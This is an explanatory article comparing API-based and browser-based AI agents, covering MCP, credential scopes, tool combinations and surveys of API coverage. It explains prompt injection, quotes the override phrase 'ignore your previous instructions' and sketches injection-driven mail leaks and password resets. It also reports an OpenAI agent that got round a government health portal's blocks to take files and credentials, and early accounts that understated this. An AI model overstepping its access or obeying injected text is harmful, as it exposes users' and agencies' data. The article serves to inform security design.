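# What AI agents can do through APIs, and when they fall back on a web browser

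## Two ways for a language model to act on software

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop, in which it chooses an action, receives the result, and chooses again until the task ends. Much of what people want agents to do takes place in software run by others, such as calendars, shops and ticketing systems. An agent can reach that software through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data or actions from another in a documented format. It can also click, type and scroll through the web pages built for human users. An API agent acts only through API calls, a browsing agent uses the web pages, and a hybrid agent can do both.

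### The loop and the tool call

A language model produces text, so it can write a cancellation e-mail but cannot send it by itself. Developers solve this with tools, which are operations that the model can request by name, with arguments, and that a program then carries out. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says of the company's Claude models: "The model never runs anything on its own."

The developer first describes each tool's name, purpose and arguments. The developer's program sends these descriptions to the model with the user's request, and the model either answers in ordinary text or outputs a tool call. In an example from Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* about the weather in San Francisco, the call contains a tool name (`get_weather`), an identifier for the call, and two arguments, a location and a temperature unit. The program reads these, runs the code for that tool, and sends the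 output back labelled with the same identifier. The model reads the output and either calls another tool or writes its answer. This loop ends when the model stops calling tools, or when something else, such as a length limit, cuts it short.

The model receives a tool's description before the call and the result afterwards, but not the code behind the tool. It therefore has to guess how to use a tool if the description is vague, or what went wrong if the error message is uninformative. Each pass through the loop also takes time and money, because the model has to process the conversation again with the new result added. A task that needs one call is therefore much cheaper than the same task split into ten dependent steps.

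### Endpoints, MCP and the terminal

A web API consists of endpoints, each of which combines an address and a method to perform one kind of operation. Google's *Events*, a reference page for the Google Calendar API, documents the endpoint that creates a calendar event. The method is POST, which web programs use to submit data, and the address contains the calendar's identifier, or "primary" for the user's main calendar. The body of the request is a set of named fields. Only the start and end times are required, and dozens of optional fields cover details such as guests, reminders and colour. If the request succeeds, the API returns the new event as a structured record with the same named fields. The sample code in Google's *Create events* reads a link to the event directly from that record, without having to search a web page.

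A developer can connect the endpoint to the model by writing a tool by hand, but then every application needs its own wrapper for every service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common format in which services offer tools to language models, so one wrapper can serve many applications. According to MCP's *Architecture overview*, the application that runs the model connects to an MCP server, a program that offers tools, and sends it a `tools/list` request. The server returns each tool's name, description and expected arguments. The application combines the tools from all its servers into one list for the model. When the model picks a tool, the application sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and arguments, then passes the result back to the model. Google runs an MCP server for Calendar, and Google's *MCP Reference* describes such servers as proxies that translate between an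 external system and an AI application. An agent restricted to an MCP server can use only the functions that the server's author wrapped, even if the underlying API has more endpoints.

A terminal gives the model more freedom. The developer supplies a command line and a place to store files, and the model writes and runs its own code, including code that calls APIs directly. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) describes agents of both kinds trying to order an iPad Pro through a company's service catalogue. The MCP agent found the item but had no tool for placing an order, so it filed a support ticket instead and failed the task. The terminal agent's early requests also failed, some because of misplaced quotation marks and some because it had guessed the wrong address. It then saved the request to a file, tried other endpoints and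 completed the order. This is one illustrative run, and the researchers used publicly available MCP servers without extending them. As they acknowledge, the failure reflects the tools those servers provided, and an agent with a broader set might have completed the order.

Vendors have started to build for this kind of use. InfoQ's *Google Workspace CLI* (2026) describes a command-line program for people and agents that covers Drive, Gmail, Calendar and Google's other office services. According to heise online's *Control Gmail, Docs and Calendar via Terminal* (2026), the program builds its commands from Google's own directory of its APIs. A new endpoint should therefore become available as a command without anyone writing a wrapper for it.

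### What a browsing agent receives, and what it can do

A browsing agent runs in the same loop and also acts through tool calls, but its tools act on web pages. Its main source of information is usually the accessibility tree, an outline of a page's links, buttons, headings and text boxes that browsers build for screen readers and similar aids. In Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the program that drives the browser sends the model this outline as text, with a tag on every element. A link labelled "Getting started" might have the tag `ref_2`, and a search box `ref_3`. To click the link, the model makes a tool call with `ref_2`, and the program finds that element and clicks it.

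Playwright, a browser-automation tool from Microsoft, works in much the same way and offers its browser actions over MCP. MCP can carry clicks as well as API calls, so an agent that "uses MCP" may be taking either route.

Some content, such as a drawing surface, an embedded video or a remote desktop, may have no useful entry in the tree. For these, the model gets a screenshot and gives the pixel position to click. Anthropic recommends element tags where the page allows them, because a tag still works after the layout shifts and a pixel position may not. Reading the tree also often uses fewer tokens (the units of text that a model processes and providers bill for) than reading an image. For a long article, the agent can request only the visible text.

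Anthropic's toolset has 27 actions switched on by default, including opening an address, going back, clicking in several ways, hovering, dragging, scrolling, typing, pressing keys, setting the value of a form field, waiting, and managing tabs. Four more, including uploading files and running JavaScript inside the page, stay off until the developer enables them. The model can request several actions in one turn. The program runs them in order and stops at the first failure, because the later actions depend on the earlier ones succeeding. Tags expire when the page changes substantially, and the agent has to read the page again before continuing.

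### One meeting, scheduled both ways

Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *API Agents vs. GUI Agents*, illustrate the two routes with a small task: schedule a one-hour meeting on Google Calendar for "LLM Agent" at 4:00 PM on March 8. (GUI stands for graphical user interface. Their term "GUI agent" also covers agents that operate desktop and phone applications, of which browsing agents are one kind.)

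Through the API, the task is a single request to the endpoint that creates events. With Google's field names, the body could look like this:

```
{
  "summary": "LLM Agent",
  "start": {"dateTime": "2025-03-08T16:00:00",
            "timeZone": "America/Los_Angeles"},
  "end":   {"dateTime": "2025-03-08T17:00:00",
            "timeZone": "America/Los_Angeles"}
}
```

The API requires a year and a time zone, which the user's instruction doesn't include, so the agent has to look them up or assume them. The user must also have already given the agent permission to use the calendar. The agent can then create the event with one call, and the reply contains the finished event.

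Google's *Create an event* gives people four steps in the browser: open Calendar, click Create, add a title and any details, and click Save. A browsing agent opens the address, reads the page and clicks Create. The form's fields have no tags until the form is open, so the agent reads the page again, then types the title, sets the date, start time and end time, and clicks Save. A careful agent reads the page once more to check that the meeting is there and on the right day. That makes about ten actions over several turns of the model. In some views, Google's page also has a box that accepts a phrase such as "Tennis practice at 5pm", and an agent that notices it can skip part of the form.

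The routes also differ when something goes wrong halfway. Suppose the connection drops just as the agent is saving the event. Google's API lets the caller choose the event's identifier in advance, so a second attempt with the same identifier won't create a duplicate. A browsing agent has to check the calendar to see whether the event was saved.

### The comparison, and how well it holds up

Zhang and colleagues extend the contrast to nine dimensions:

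| Dimension | API agents | GUI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Text descriptions of API calls | Screenshots or accessibility trees |
| Reliability | Higher, given well-defined endpoints | Lower, because layouts change and the agent can misread them |
| Efficiency | One call can do a complex task | Many small actions |
| Availability | Published or pre-defined APIs only | Any visible element |
| Flexibility | Existing APIs set the limit | Adapts to features nobody exposed |
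| Security | Controls on each endpoint | Riskier, with broad access to the interface |
| Maintainability | Stable while API versions last | A redesign can break it |
| Transparency | Work often happens out of sight | A person can watch each step |
| Human-like interaction | None | Imitates a user's actions |

This comparison dates from March 2025 and is based on reasoning, not an experiment. The efficiency row has held up, but the reliability row is less clear. In tests of four newer models on business software, Bechard and colleagues found that web agents were about as successful as terminal agents with three of the models, but cost two to eight times as much overall. The transparency row is also debatable. A person can follow clicks on a screen more easily than API traffic, but a log of API requests is an exact, searchable record of what the agent did.

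The definition used for the table is also narrower than current practice. Zhang and colleagues have in mind an agent that picks from a fixed list of functions and does not write full programs. A terminal agent has no such list, but it still cannot call an endpoint that the provider never built.

Security depends on how each route determines what the agent may do. An API credential carries scopes, which define the operations it permits. Google Calendar's scopes range from viewing a user's availability, to viewing events, to creating, changing and deleting them. Google advises developers to request the narrowest scope that meets their needs. An agent whose credential covers only availability cannot create a meeting, whatever the model outputs.

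An agent using a browser acts through a session, the user's logged-in state on a site. Cookies usually carry the session. They are small pieces of data that the site stores in the browser and the browser sends back with each request. A session gives the agent the user's full rights on that site, so an agent that can add a meeting to a calendar can also delete next month's appointments.

Broad rights matter more because of prompt injection, in which someone places text in material an agent reads so that the agent takes it for an instruction. A web page might contain the words "ignore your previous instructions" followed by a new task, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude sometimes follows such text even when it conflicts with what the user asked. An API agent can encounter such text in an e-mail or event description it fetches, but a browsing agent may encounter it on any page it opens.

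### Why agents need both routes

On this comparison, an agent with a suitable API has little reason to open a browser for a job like the meeting. The drawback, in the availability row, is that an API agent cannot use a feature the provider has left out of its API, however capable the model. A product's API coverage is the share of what people can do in it that its official APIs also allow, and it is often well short of complete. A browsing agent depends much less on what the provider chose to support. According to Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use*, the main attraction of agents that click and type is that they can work in applications that nobody designed for automation.

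Many systems therefore combine API calls with use of the graphical interface. Zhang and colleagues describe a bank's loan-approval agent that checks the applicant's credit score through an API, then updates a customer database through its web pages because the database has no suitable endpoint. UFO, a Windows agent built by members of the same group, uses an application's API where one exists and the screen where none does. Browser fallback is the same approach on the web, where an agent uses the browser for a step that the API cannot do or has failed to do.

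An agent needs fewer steps to do a task through an API than through web pages, and its access is easier to limit, but it can use an API only where a provider has built one. It can use web pages for any job a person can do in a browser, though this gives it far more access than most tasks need.

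## How each added tool widens what an agent can do

An agent can take an action only if a tool supports it, the agent's credentials permit it, and the model can choose the right tool and fill in its arguments correctly. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives the example of ChatGPT, which can reach a user's Google Drive only if the user gives it a dedicated Drive tool, a browser with the Google login, or a code-running tool with API tokens.

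### What happens when a condition fails

Without a suitable tool, the model can only describe the action or try something else. The MCP agent that could not place the iPad order filed a support ticket instead. If the agent has the tool but its credential doesn't permit the action, it can send the request, but the server rejects it, usually with an error message. The model can then ask the user for more access, give up, or look for another way to get access.

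A valid call that does the wrong thing is harder to catch than a misplaced quotation mark, which causes an error and lets the agent try again. If a user asks the agent to e-mail Anna about a late payment and the address book contains two Annas, the agent may write to the wrong one. The mail server will deliver the message because the request is valid and permitted. Stein mentions agents in real use that had tools capable of irreversible damage and, by mistake, deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records.

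Different people control these conditions. The developer picks the tools, the user or an administrator grants the credentials, and the company that trains the model largely determines how well it uses them. A developer can therefore enable an agent to do more by switching to a better model, without adding a tool.

### New actions, combinations and further tools

A new tool adds its own operations, which the agent can also combine with those it already had. An agent with ten tools has 45 possible pairs, and an eleventh tool adds ten more. This count is only a rough guide, because most pairs are useless and longer sequences matter too. Stein notes that some actions are harmful only in combination, and a developer who reviews each tool separately doesn't check the combinations.

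Some tools also let the agent get more tools. With a terminal, it can write its own code to call API endpoints that nobody has built a tool for. With a browser, it can sign up for a service its developer never considered. Many services let a logged-in user create an API key on a settings page, so an agent with both a browser and a terminal could create a key, save it, and use it in its own code. The key may keep working after the browser session ends.

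AI systems already help build many of the tools that agents use. Stein found signs of AI coding assistants in 6% of new MCP servers in January 2025 and 62% in February 2026. This mostly reflects developers using assistants to write software, rather than agents building tools for themselves during a task, though the technical process is much the same. Stein warns that counting public tools will become uninformative if agents start building private ones as they need them.

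### An assistant that reads mail, sends it and browses

An assistant might start with permission to read its user's mail. Its developer might later let it send mail, then give it access to the user's browser.

| Tools | New actions | New combinations | Harms that need two tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Search the inbox, summarise a thread, find an attachment | None | None |
| Read and send | Write to anyone | Answer a question from old messages, forward a contract | Sending private mail to a stranger, or a fraudulent reply that draws on a real thread |
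| Read, send and browse | Open public pages, act on sites where the user is logged in | Confirm a booking from a link in a message, look up a price and send it to a customer | Resetting a password through the inbox, or copying private mail into a web form |

An assistant that can only read mail can still mislead its user with a bad summary. A stranger can also send it a prompt injection, such as an instruction to forward last month's invoices. The model might try to follow the instruction, but it can't forward anything. If the assistant can also send mail, the same message can cause a leak, because the assistant can find the invoices with one tool and send them with the other.

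Removing the sending tool after adding a browser would not fully close this gap, because the assistant could still read the invoices and paste them into a form on the attacker's website.

The password reset uses both the browser and the inbox. The assistant opens a shop's login page, clicks "Forgot password", follows the link in the shop's e-mail, and sets a new password. It can now use an account the user wasn't logged in to. If the site also required a code from the user's phone, the assistant couldn't get in, but it could read a code sent by e-mail.

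### Why a browser adds more than most tools

A mail tool works with one mail service, while a browser works with the public web and every site where the user is logged in. If the user signs in to a bank on Monday, an agent sharing that browser can open the bank's pages on Tuesday without any change to its tools. Because a session carries the user's full rights, the agent already has the tool and the permission for a great many actions, and is limited mainly by how well the model can operate the pages. An agent in a fresh browser, without the user's cookies, can do much less until someone logs it in.

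A browser is also harder to supervise because it can do so many things. A click might open a menu or submit a payment. Stein contrasts browsers with a tool that transfers cryptocurrency, which a developer can simply block because its purpose and risk are clear. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets users allow or block specific narrow tools but asks them to review riskier general ones, such as fetching data from websites. Stein expects these reviews to become burdensome as general tools spread.

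### What developers publish and install

Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, also counted the tools that developers had made public through MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein collected the servers from the code-sharing site GitHub and from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers. Of 73,338 candidates, 19,388 remained after Stein removed duplicates, servers that no user had starred, and entries that were not MCP servers. The remaining servers offered 177,436 tools.

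Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorted the tools by whether they read data, analyse it, or change something outside the agent. Fourteen human reviewers each labelled 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

| What the tool does | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Reads | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Analyses | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Acts | 36.0% | 64.8% |

About 90,000 of the tools read data and 64,000 take actions. The action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months, mainly because of tools that control a browser or a whole computer. Among servers from registered companies, their share rose from 21% to 71%.

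General-purpose tools, such as browsers and code runners, make up 14.3% of published tools but 45.4% of downloads. Of those downloads, 94% were of tools that can act, while 95% of downloads of reading tools were of narrow ones. The split between general and narrow tools is less reliable than the one between reading and acting, because human reviewers agreed with Claude less often about it (72%).

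The download figures need some caution. They cover only 3,854 of the servers and count installations, so one installation counts the same whether the developer tries the server once or uses it every day. They also leave out the ready-made connectors in chatbots and many servers that run remotely. Stein treats each installation as one use of every tool on the server. A browser server with twenty tools for clicking and typing therefore adds twenty uses of action tools per installation, which probably inflates their share. The growth in browser tools is easier to believe than the exact 65%.

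Software development accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Riskier uses are growing from a small base. Stein counted 47 servers with tools for making payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026. In medicine, the public tools process images but do not authorise prescriptions.

### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent obtained non-public files from an Australian government website while looking for health statistics. It was researching government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). The agent used an experimental, internal-only model that did not have all the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI intended its models to answer such questions from published statistics, according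 to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

The agent had trouble finding the figures. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs the country's public health insurance. It retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the portal holds only aggregated data and called the impact "relatively minor", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

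OpenAI discovered the incident while reviewing old training and evaluation runs, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament show that its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September, through an inbox for tips from the public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach two weeks later. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its handling of the response.

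The first accounts understated what the agents had accessed. In an e-mail on 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but it later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. Marles said that the agents' activity on three other agencies' websites appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI later said that a system at one of those agencies, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, had also returned operational logs and configuration data.

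The agent did not have permission to open the Medicare files. Albanese said it had found a way around the portal's blocks. Credentials therefore limit an agent only as far as the server enforces them, and a capable model may find gaps in that enforcement. An agent whose only tool returned published Medicare tables could not have tried to open the files. This was one incident involving a model with reduced safeguards, so it doesn't show how often publicly released agents behave this way.

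The Australian government has since accepted all the recommendations of a review into the breach. The recommendations include requiring AI companies to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, as The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reported in November. The government also plans an AI regulator that can impose penalties.

### When tools lower performance

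Giving a model a tool can also make it worse at a task. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested three models that were small or already dated. Each model answered questions either with tools or by reasoning step by step in text. For the school-level arithmetic problems in GSM8K, the agent had a calculator. For HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, it could also search and read sentences and compare values. To make the questions harder, the researchers had another model add distracting material, such as related but useless background.

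| Model | GSM8K, no tools | GSM8K, with tools | HotPotQA, no tools | HotPotQA, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 85.44% | 52.08% | 74.79% | 72.32% |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.40% | 75.76% | 84.15% | 83.03% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.72% | 76.60% | 87.06% | 86.44% |

All three models did better without tools, by a wide margin in arithmetic and by 0.62 to 2.47 percentage points on HotPotQA. To find out why, the researchers added the parts of tool calling one at a time. For GPT-4.1-mini on GSM8K, a prompt in the tool-calling format, with no actual tool, lowered the score by 3.96 points. Adding a dummy calculator that returned no useful result lowered it by another 37.92. Replacing the dummy with a working calculator raised the score by 27.76 points, which still left it 14.12 points below the score without tools.

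The calculator mostly helped GPT-4.1-mini with problems it could solve without one. The model answered 780 problems correctly with a working calculator but incorrectly with a dummy one, and it had solved 744 of those without any tool.

The researchers attribute the large loss at the middle step to the overhead of calling tools. Some of it may come from the dummy calculator, which returns nothing useful and could derail a model that would otherwise have solved the problem. That would change how the loss divides between the steps, but not the overall 14-point gap. Distracting text doesn't explain the gap. On the original arithmetic problems, GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.20% without tools and 75.40% with them, and the gap was also wider than average for both Qwen models.

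A small trained add-on can recover part of the loss. When the agent is about to answer, the add-on decides whether it should take another step with its tools first. On a separate set of arithmetic problems, this raised Qwen3-4B's score from 50.64% to 69.12%, and an extra step for checking its work brought the score to 74.88%. GPT-4.1-mini gained much less.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues compared tools with no tools, so their results don't show that adding a tool to an agent that already has many makes it worse. In a more direct comparison, an agent with seven general tools outperformed one with 83 narrow ones. The arithmetic result also concerns a tool that duplicates something the model can already do. But a model cannot send an e-mail without a tool, so a mail tool can be worth having even if it makes the model perform somewhat worse.

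## What people can do in software that APIs leave out

A mail service may let people set an out-of-office reply on its settings page but have no API endpoint for it. *Agent-Callable Feature Coverage* (Peng, 2026) estimated how common such gaps are by listing what people can do in 30 well-known products and checking whether an official API could do the same.

### What counts as a capability

Peng counts capabilities, which are functions that a product offers to people and that achieve a goal they would recognise as useful. Exporting a video as an MP4 file is a capability, but clicking the export button isn't, because nobody wants the click for its own sake. Writing a record to the database isn't one either, because the user never sees it happen. Counting every menu and button would give far too much weight to exporting, since a video editor's export screen may have a dozen of them that all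 serve that one purpose.

An API covers a capability if the vendor officially offers a stable way for a program to get the same result, or one close enough. Web APIs, command-line programs and MCP servers all count if they come from the vendor. Browser automation doesn't count, since the vendor has done nothing to support it. Peng also excludes third-party wrappers that the vendor hasn't endorsed, and undocumented endpoints that a site's own pages may use.

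### Three scores and two formulas

Each capability gets three scores from 0 to 3:

| Score | Accessibility: can an agent call it? | Discoverability: can an agent find and understand it? | Controllability: can an agent use it safely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No API | No documentation, or only documents written for people | Basic login only |
| 1 | Incomplete API, for example read-only | Machine-readable list of operations with minimal descriptions | Credentials with scopes |
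| 2 | Full API | Detailed descriptions, with examples and limits on arguments | Labels that mark operations as reading, writing or destructive |
| 3 | Full API with ways to verify the result and repeat a request safely | Hints for models, and operations that an agent can look up as it runs | Human confirmation, recovery procedures and a record of actions |

A capability with no API scores 0 on all three, because there is nothing to document or control. Peng combines the scores in two ways:

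```
callable coverage = capabilities with accessibility of 2 or 3
                    -----------------------------------------
                               all capabilities

composite score   = average, over all capabilities, of
                    (accessibility + discoverability + controllability) / 9
```

The composite is what Peng calls agent-callable feature coverage. Suppose a project-management product has just four capabilities:

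| Capability | Accessibility | Discoverability | Controllability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a task | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| Comment on a task | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Manage members' permissions (the API can only list them) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Set up an approval process | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the four score at least 2 for accessibility, so callable coverage is 50%. The sums add up to 17 out of a possible 36, so the composite is 0.47. If the vendor let programs change permissions as well as list them, callable coverage would rise to 75%, but the composite only to 0.50.

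Callable coverage is the better measure of what an API leaves out. The composite also falls when documentation or safety information is poor, so a score of 0.47 doesn't mean 53% of the features are missing. Peng calls the remaining 0.53 the "feature parity gap rate", which makes it easy to misread. A product that scored 2 on everything would have complete callable coverage but a composite of 0.67.

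Adding the scores also lets good documentation make up for a poor API. Peng discusses an alternative that caps each score at the lowest of the scores before it. For accessibility (A), discoverability (D) and controllability (C), the sum becomes A + min(A, D) + min(A, D, C), and the example product drops from 17 points to 15, or 0.42. Peng kept the simple sum because the average scores in the survey already decrease in that order, from 1.81 for accessibility to 1.64 for discoverability and 1.42 for controllability. Individual cases can still break the order, and Peng reports that the pattern 1-2-1, which loses a point under the alternative, is common in Notion, Airtable and BookStack.

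### Thirty products

Peng chose six products from each of five categories. A language model drafted a list of capabilities from each product's feature pages, help pages and change logs. A reviewer then merged duplicates, split compound entries and removed anything that wasn't a user's goal. This left 1,299 capabilities, with 39 to 51 per product.

An API fully covered 929 of them (71.5%) and partly covered another 214 (16.5%). The other 156 (12.0%) had no API at all. The composite scores varied widely, with a median of 0.55:

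| Category | Median composite | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tools | 0.69 | Sentry, 0.65 | GitHub, 0.79 |
| Business tools | 0.67 | QuickBooks Online, 0.54 | Stripe, 0.77 |
| Open-source, self-hosted | 0.55 | BookStack, 0.38 | Outline, 0.59 |
| Productivity tools | 0.51 | Notion, 0.35 | Slack, 0.61 |
| Creative tools | 0.41 | CapCut, 0.04 | Canva, 0.52 |

GitHub and the payments company Stripe built their products for other programs to connect to, and both have thorough safeguards, such as Stripe's test mode, in which no real money moves. CapCut, a video editor, accepts plugins but lets other programs use almost none of its editing functions. Blender, a 3D modelling program, has a composite score of only 0.40 because its Python interface has no permission scopes or risk labels, even though it covers nearly all of Blender's features.

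The median capability scored 0 or 1 for accessibility in five products: CapCut, DaVinci Resolve (another video editor), Airtable, Notion and BookStack. At least half of what people can do in each of them has no full API.

The 71.5% is a share of features, and a task may need several. If a task needed three features, each with an independent 71.5% chance of a full API, all three would have one only 37% of the time. The true figure for everyday work is probably higher because features aren't independent. For example, a vendor that lets programs create tickets will usually let them assign tickets too. The figure will be lower for requests like one of Peng's examples, which involves setting up a project-management tool, connecting it to GitHub and reporting the team's weekly progress. Peng expects an agent to find gaps in the APIs at every step except creating basic tickets.

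The survey is best treated as a rough estimate for two reasons. Peng relied on a single expert's scoring, so we can't tell how often a second scorer would disagree. Readers can check each score against the endpoint or passage Peng published for it, but two careful people could still divide a product into capabilities differently.

The choice of products probably matters more. Peng included only products with public API or developer documentation, which rules out any product without an API, so 71.5% is probably too high for software in general.

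### Testing the scores with agents

Peng also tested whether agents could complete tasks scored as callable. Peng ran ten open-source systems locally, including Gitea for hosting code, Immich for storing photos and Firefly III for personal finance. Three of the ten were in the survey. Each agent received a goal and the system's API reference, and could act only by sending web requests. Peng judged success by reading the result back through the API and querying the system's database, so an agent couldn't pass just by claiming it had finished.

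Claude Opus 4.8 completed 56 of the 58 tasks that had a full API, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 55, and Gemma 4, an open model that Peng ran locally, completed 45. All three models failed the same two tasks. The first was to create a saved view in Paperless, a document archive, and Opus left out some of the view's settings. The second was to change a setting in Immich, whose API accepts only a complete new configuration. Opus tried four times but never assembled a valid one.

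Peng then cut the reference down to the method and address of each endpoint, with no argument names, examples or explanations. Opus now completed 50 of the 58 tasks, failing six it had completed before and completing none it had previously failed. If documentation made no difference, all six changes would go in the same direction about 3% of the time.

Four of the six tasks the agent could no longer complete were in Snipe-IT, a system for tracking equipment, where requests need identifier fields that the agent couldn't guess. Opus could still create a named item without instructions in systems that follow common conventions. Peng removed nearly all the documentation, so ordinary bad documentation would probably cause fewer failures.

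A further 19 tasks had no API, and none of the models completed any of them. The setup guaranteed this result, because the agents could act only through the API, its reference contained no endpoint for these tasks, and the agents were instructed to report such tasks as impossible. Peng accepts this and uses the 19 tasks only to check that the classification and the success checks worked.

A twentieth task originally asked the agent to restore an earlier version of a page in the wiki program BookStack, whose API has no command for that. The agent recovered the same text with an ordinary edit to the page. Peng then removed the task because it could be done through an API. That was fair, but it also removed the only counterexample to the result of 0 out of 19. An agent can sometimes combine endpoints to do something that has no endpoint of its own, so callable coverage may understate what an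 API agent can do.

The agents also had administrator credentials, which most employees don't have on their company's systems. Open-source systems tend to have better APIs than many commercial ones, as Peng notes, so the test doesn't measure how well agents would do with Notion or CapCut.

### Shops, travel companies and governments

Peng's sample contains no airlines, government offices or ordinary online shops, though people might well want an agent's help with these. There is less evidence about them, and it shows only how many interfaces for machines exist, not how many features those interfaces cover.

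In April 2026, Jesus and Morrison, in *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?*, described a scan by their employer, Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites. The scan covered the 200,000 most visited domains, excluding irrelevant ones such as advertising servers. Fewer than 15 sites had either of two files that point agents to a site's APIs or its MCP server. This is a poor measure of how many sites have an API, because a company can document one for developers without publishing either file, and one of the two formats was still a draft. But it suggests that an agent arriving at an unfamiliar site will rarely find a machine-readable pointer to the site's API, if it has one.

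Online shops can adopt a more specific format, the Universal Commerce Protocol, which standardises how agents and businesses carry out a purchase. A shop announces its support in a file at a fixed address. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) found the file on 28 (6.5%) of the 429 merchant sites that could be checked for it. Retailers ran 24 of the 28 sites, and 21 of the files referred to shops on one hosted commerce platform, so much of this adoption may reflect a decision by that platform's supplier.

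The researchers work for a company that assesses merchants' readiness for agents, and they drew their sample from merchants that two payment processors publicly name as clients. The sample favours large brands, so the share among small independent shops could be quite different. Merchants use the file to announce a way to buy things, but a person may still have to use the website to change a delivery or dispute a charge.

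Agents can't always fall back on a browser. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues tried two programs that identified themselves as automated, and at 15 of the 35 travel sites in the sample, neither could read even the home page.

In *RADAR*, Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda (2026) had agents look for a way to obtain a birth certificate in 166 countries. The agents went as far as they could without logging in, then scored each government's site on six criteria. Five covered how easily an agent could use the ordinary website. The sixth was whether the government offered an interface built for machines, and most countries scored zero on it.

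The test covered one service per country, and an agent that overlooked an API would have recorded that there was none. The agents themselves also graded the sites, although another model reviewed their logs. The exact scores are therefore doubtful, but in most countries an agent will probably have to use the website for a routine task such as getting a birth certificate.

The same researchers asked chatbots to explain 20 public services in each country. On a scale of 0 to 10, the explanations scored 2.37 points higher on average than the agents' attempts to reach a service. The size of this gap means little because the two scores measure different things, but the gap has no clear relation to national income (the rank correlation was −0.09). Jordan and colleagues take the lack of a relation to mean that the obstacles come more from how governments build their sites than from how much money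 they have.

### Why features are missing

The simplest reason a feature is missing from an API is that nobody built an endpoint for it. Peng traces this to the original purpose of most APIs, which was to let other programs exchange records with a product. APIs therefore handle creating, reading, updating and deleting tickets, contacts or invoices well. Other programs had less need to design a dashboard or set up an approval process, so vendors tended to offer such features only in the interface. As a result, administrative and analytical features are often missing even from good APIs. Peng's examples of features with no API at all include Notion's AI functions and Airtable's formula builder.

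More capabilities have a partial API (214) than no API at all (156). Many partial APIs are read-only, so an agent can report a setting but not change it. Others lack options that people have on the screen. Developers can easily overlook these gaps, because an endpoint with the right name exists and the problem appears only when the agent tries to use it. Some vendors may keep an endpoint read-only out of caution, for example so that a program can't alter a company's payroll.

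Peng considers the gap in creative software more fundamental, because moving shapes or trimming clips is hard to break up into separate API calls. The survey supports this only in part. CapCut and DaVinci Resolve score very low, but Blender's API covers nearly everything, and Canva has a higher composite score than Trello, where users mostly move cards between lists. A vendor can also let programs directly edit the positions, sizes and colours of the objects in a drawing.

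Companies can also decide against an API for commercial reasons. A company that earns money from advertising wants people to see its pages, and a shop may not want competitors to collect its prices automatically. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has refused to offer an endpoint or never got round to it. Peng thinks the general pattern comes more from history than from deliberate design. That is plausible for the 30 products in the survey, but their vendors all chose to document some kind of programming interface, so the survey would miss the companies most opposed to one.

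An API can also disappear or become too expensive. In 2023, Twitter (now X) withdrew most free access to its API, and Reddit began charging apps that used its API heavily. The developer of Apollo, a popular app for reading Reddit, estimated that the new charges would cost him about $20 million a year and closed the app that June. People could still read Reddit in a browser. Peng's scores don't account for price, so a feature counts as fully callable even if a developer can't afford the API and their agent therefore can't use it.

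### Whether the API should match the interface

Peng argues that vendors should close these gaps. The "GUI–API parity principle" holds that an agent should be able to do through an API whatever a person can do through a product's interface, with suitable safety information attached. Peng reasons that because agents can now operate graphical interfaces, leaving a feature out of the API doesn't keep them from using it. They click through the screen instead, without a credential that limits them to certain operations or the structured errors that an API returns.

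Peng compares making APIs fuller with making software accessible to people with disabilities. Developers added labels and keyboard controls to existing programs, without having to write separate ones for blind users, and the changes helped other users too. A fuller API would likewise help ordinary integrations and testing tools as well as agents.

The argument is weaker where a site can keep browsing agents out, as some of the travel companies appear to do. Such a company can refuse agents access through both the browser and an API, so the threat of uncontrolled clicking gives it little reason to build an API. Jordan and colleagues also point out that a barrier to agents may be a legitimate security control, and their scores deliberately don't address which barriers should be removed.

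Extending APIs faster than their safeguards is also risky. Of the 1,143 capabilities in Peng's survey with at least a partial API, 42.9% had only a login or scopes to control how an agent used them, with no label to warn it that an operation was destructive and no step requiring a person to confirm it. A vendor may also think a feature is safe from programs because it exists only on screen, when an agent can get the same effect through other endpoints. The BookStack agent did this harmlessly when it restored a page without a restore command.

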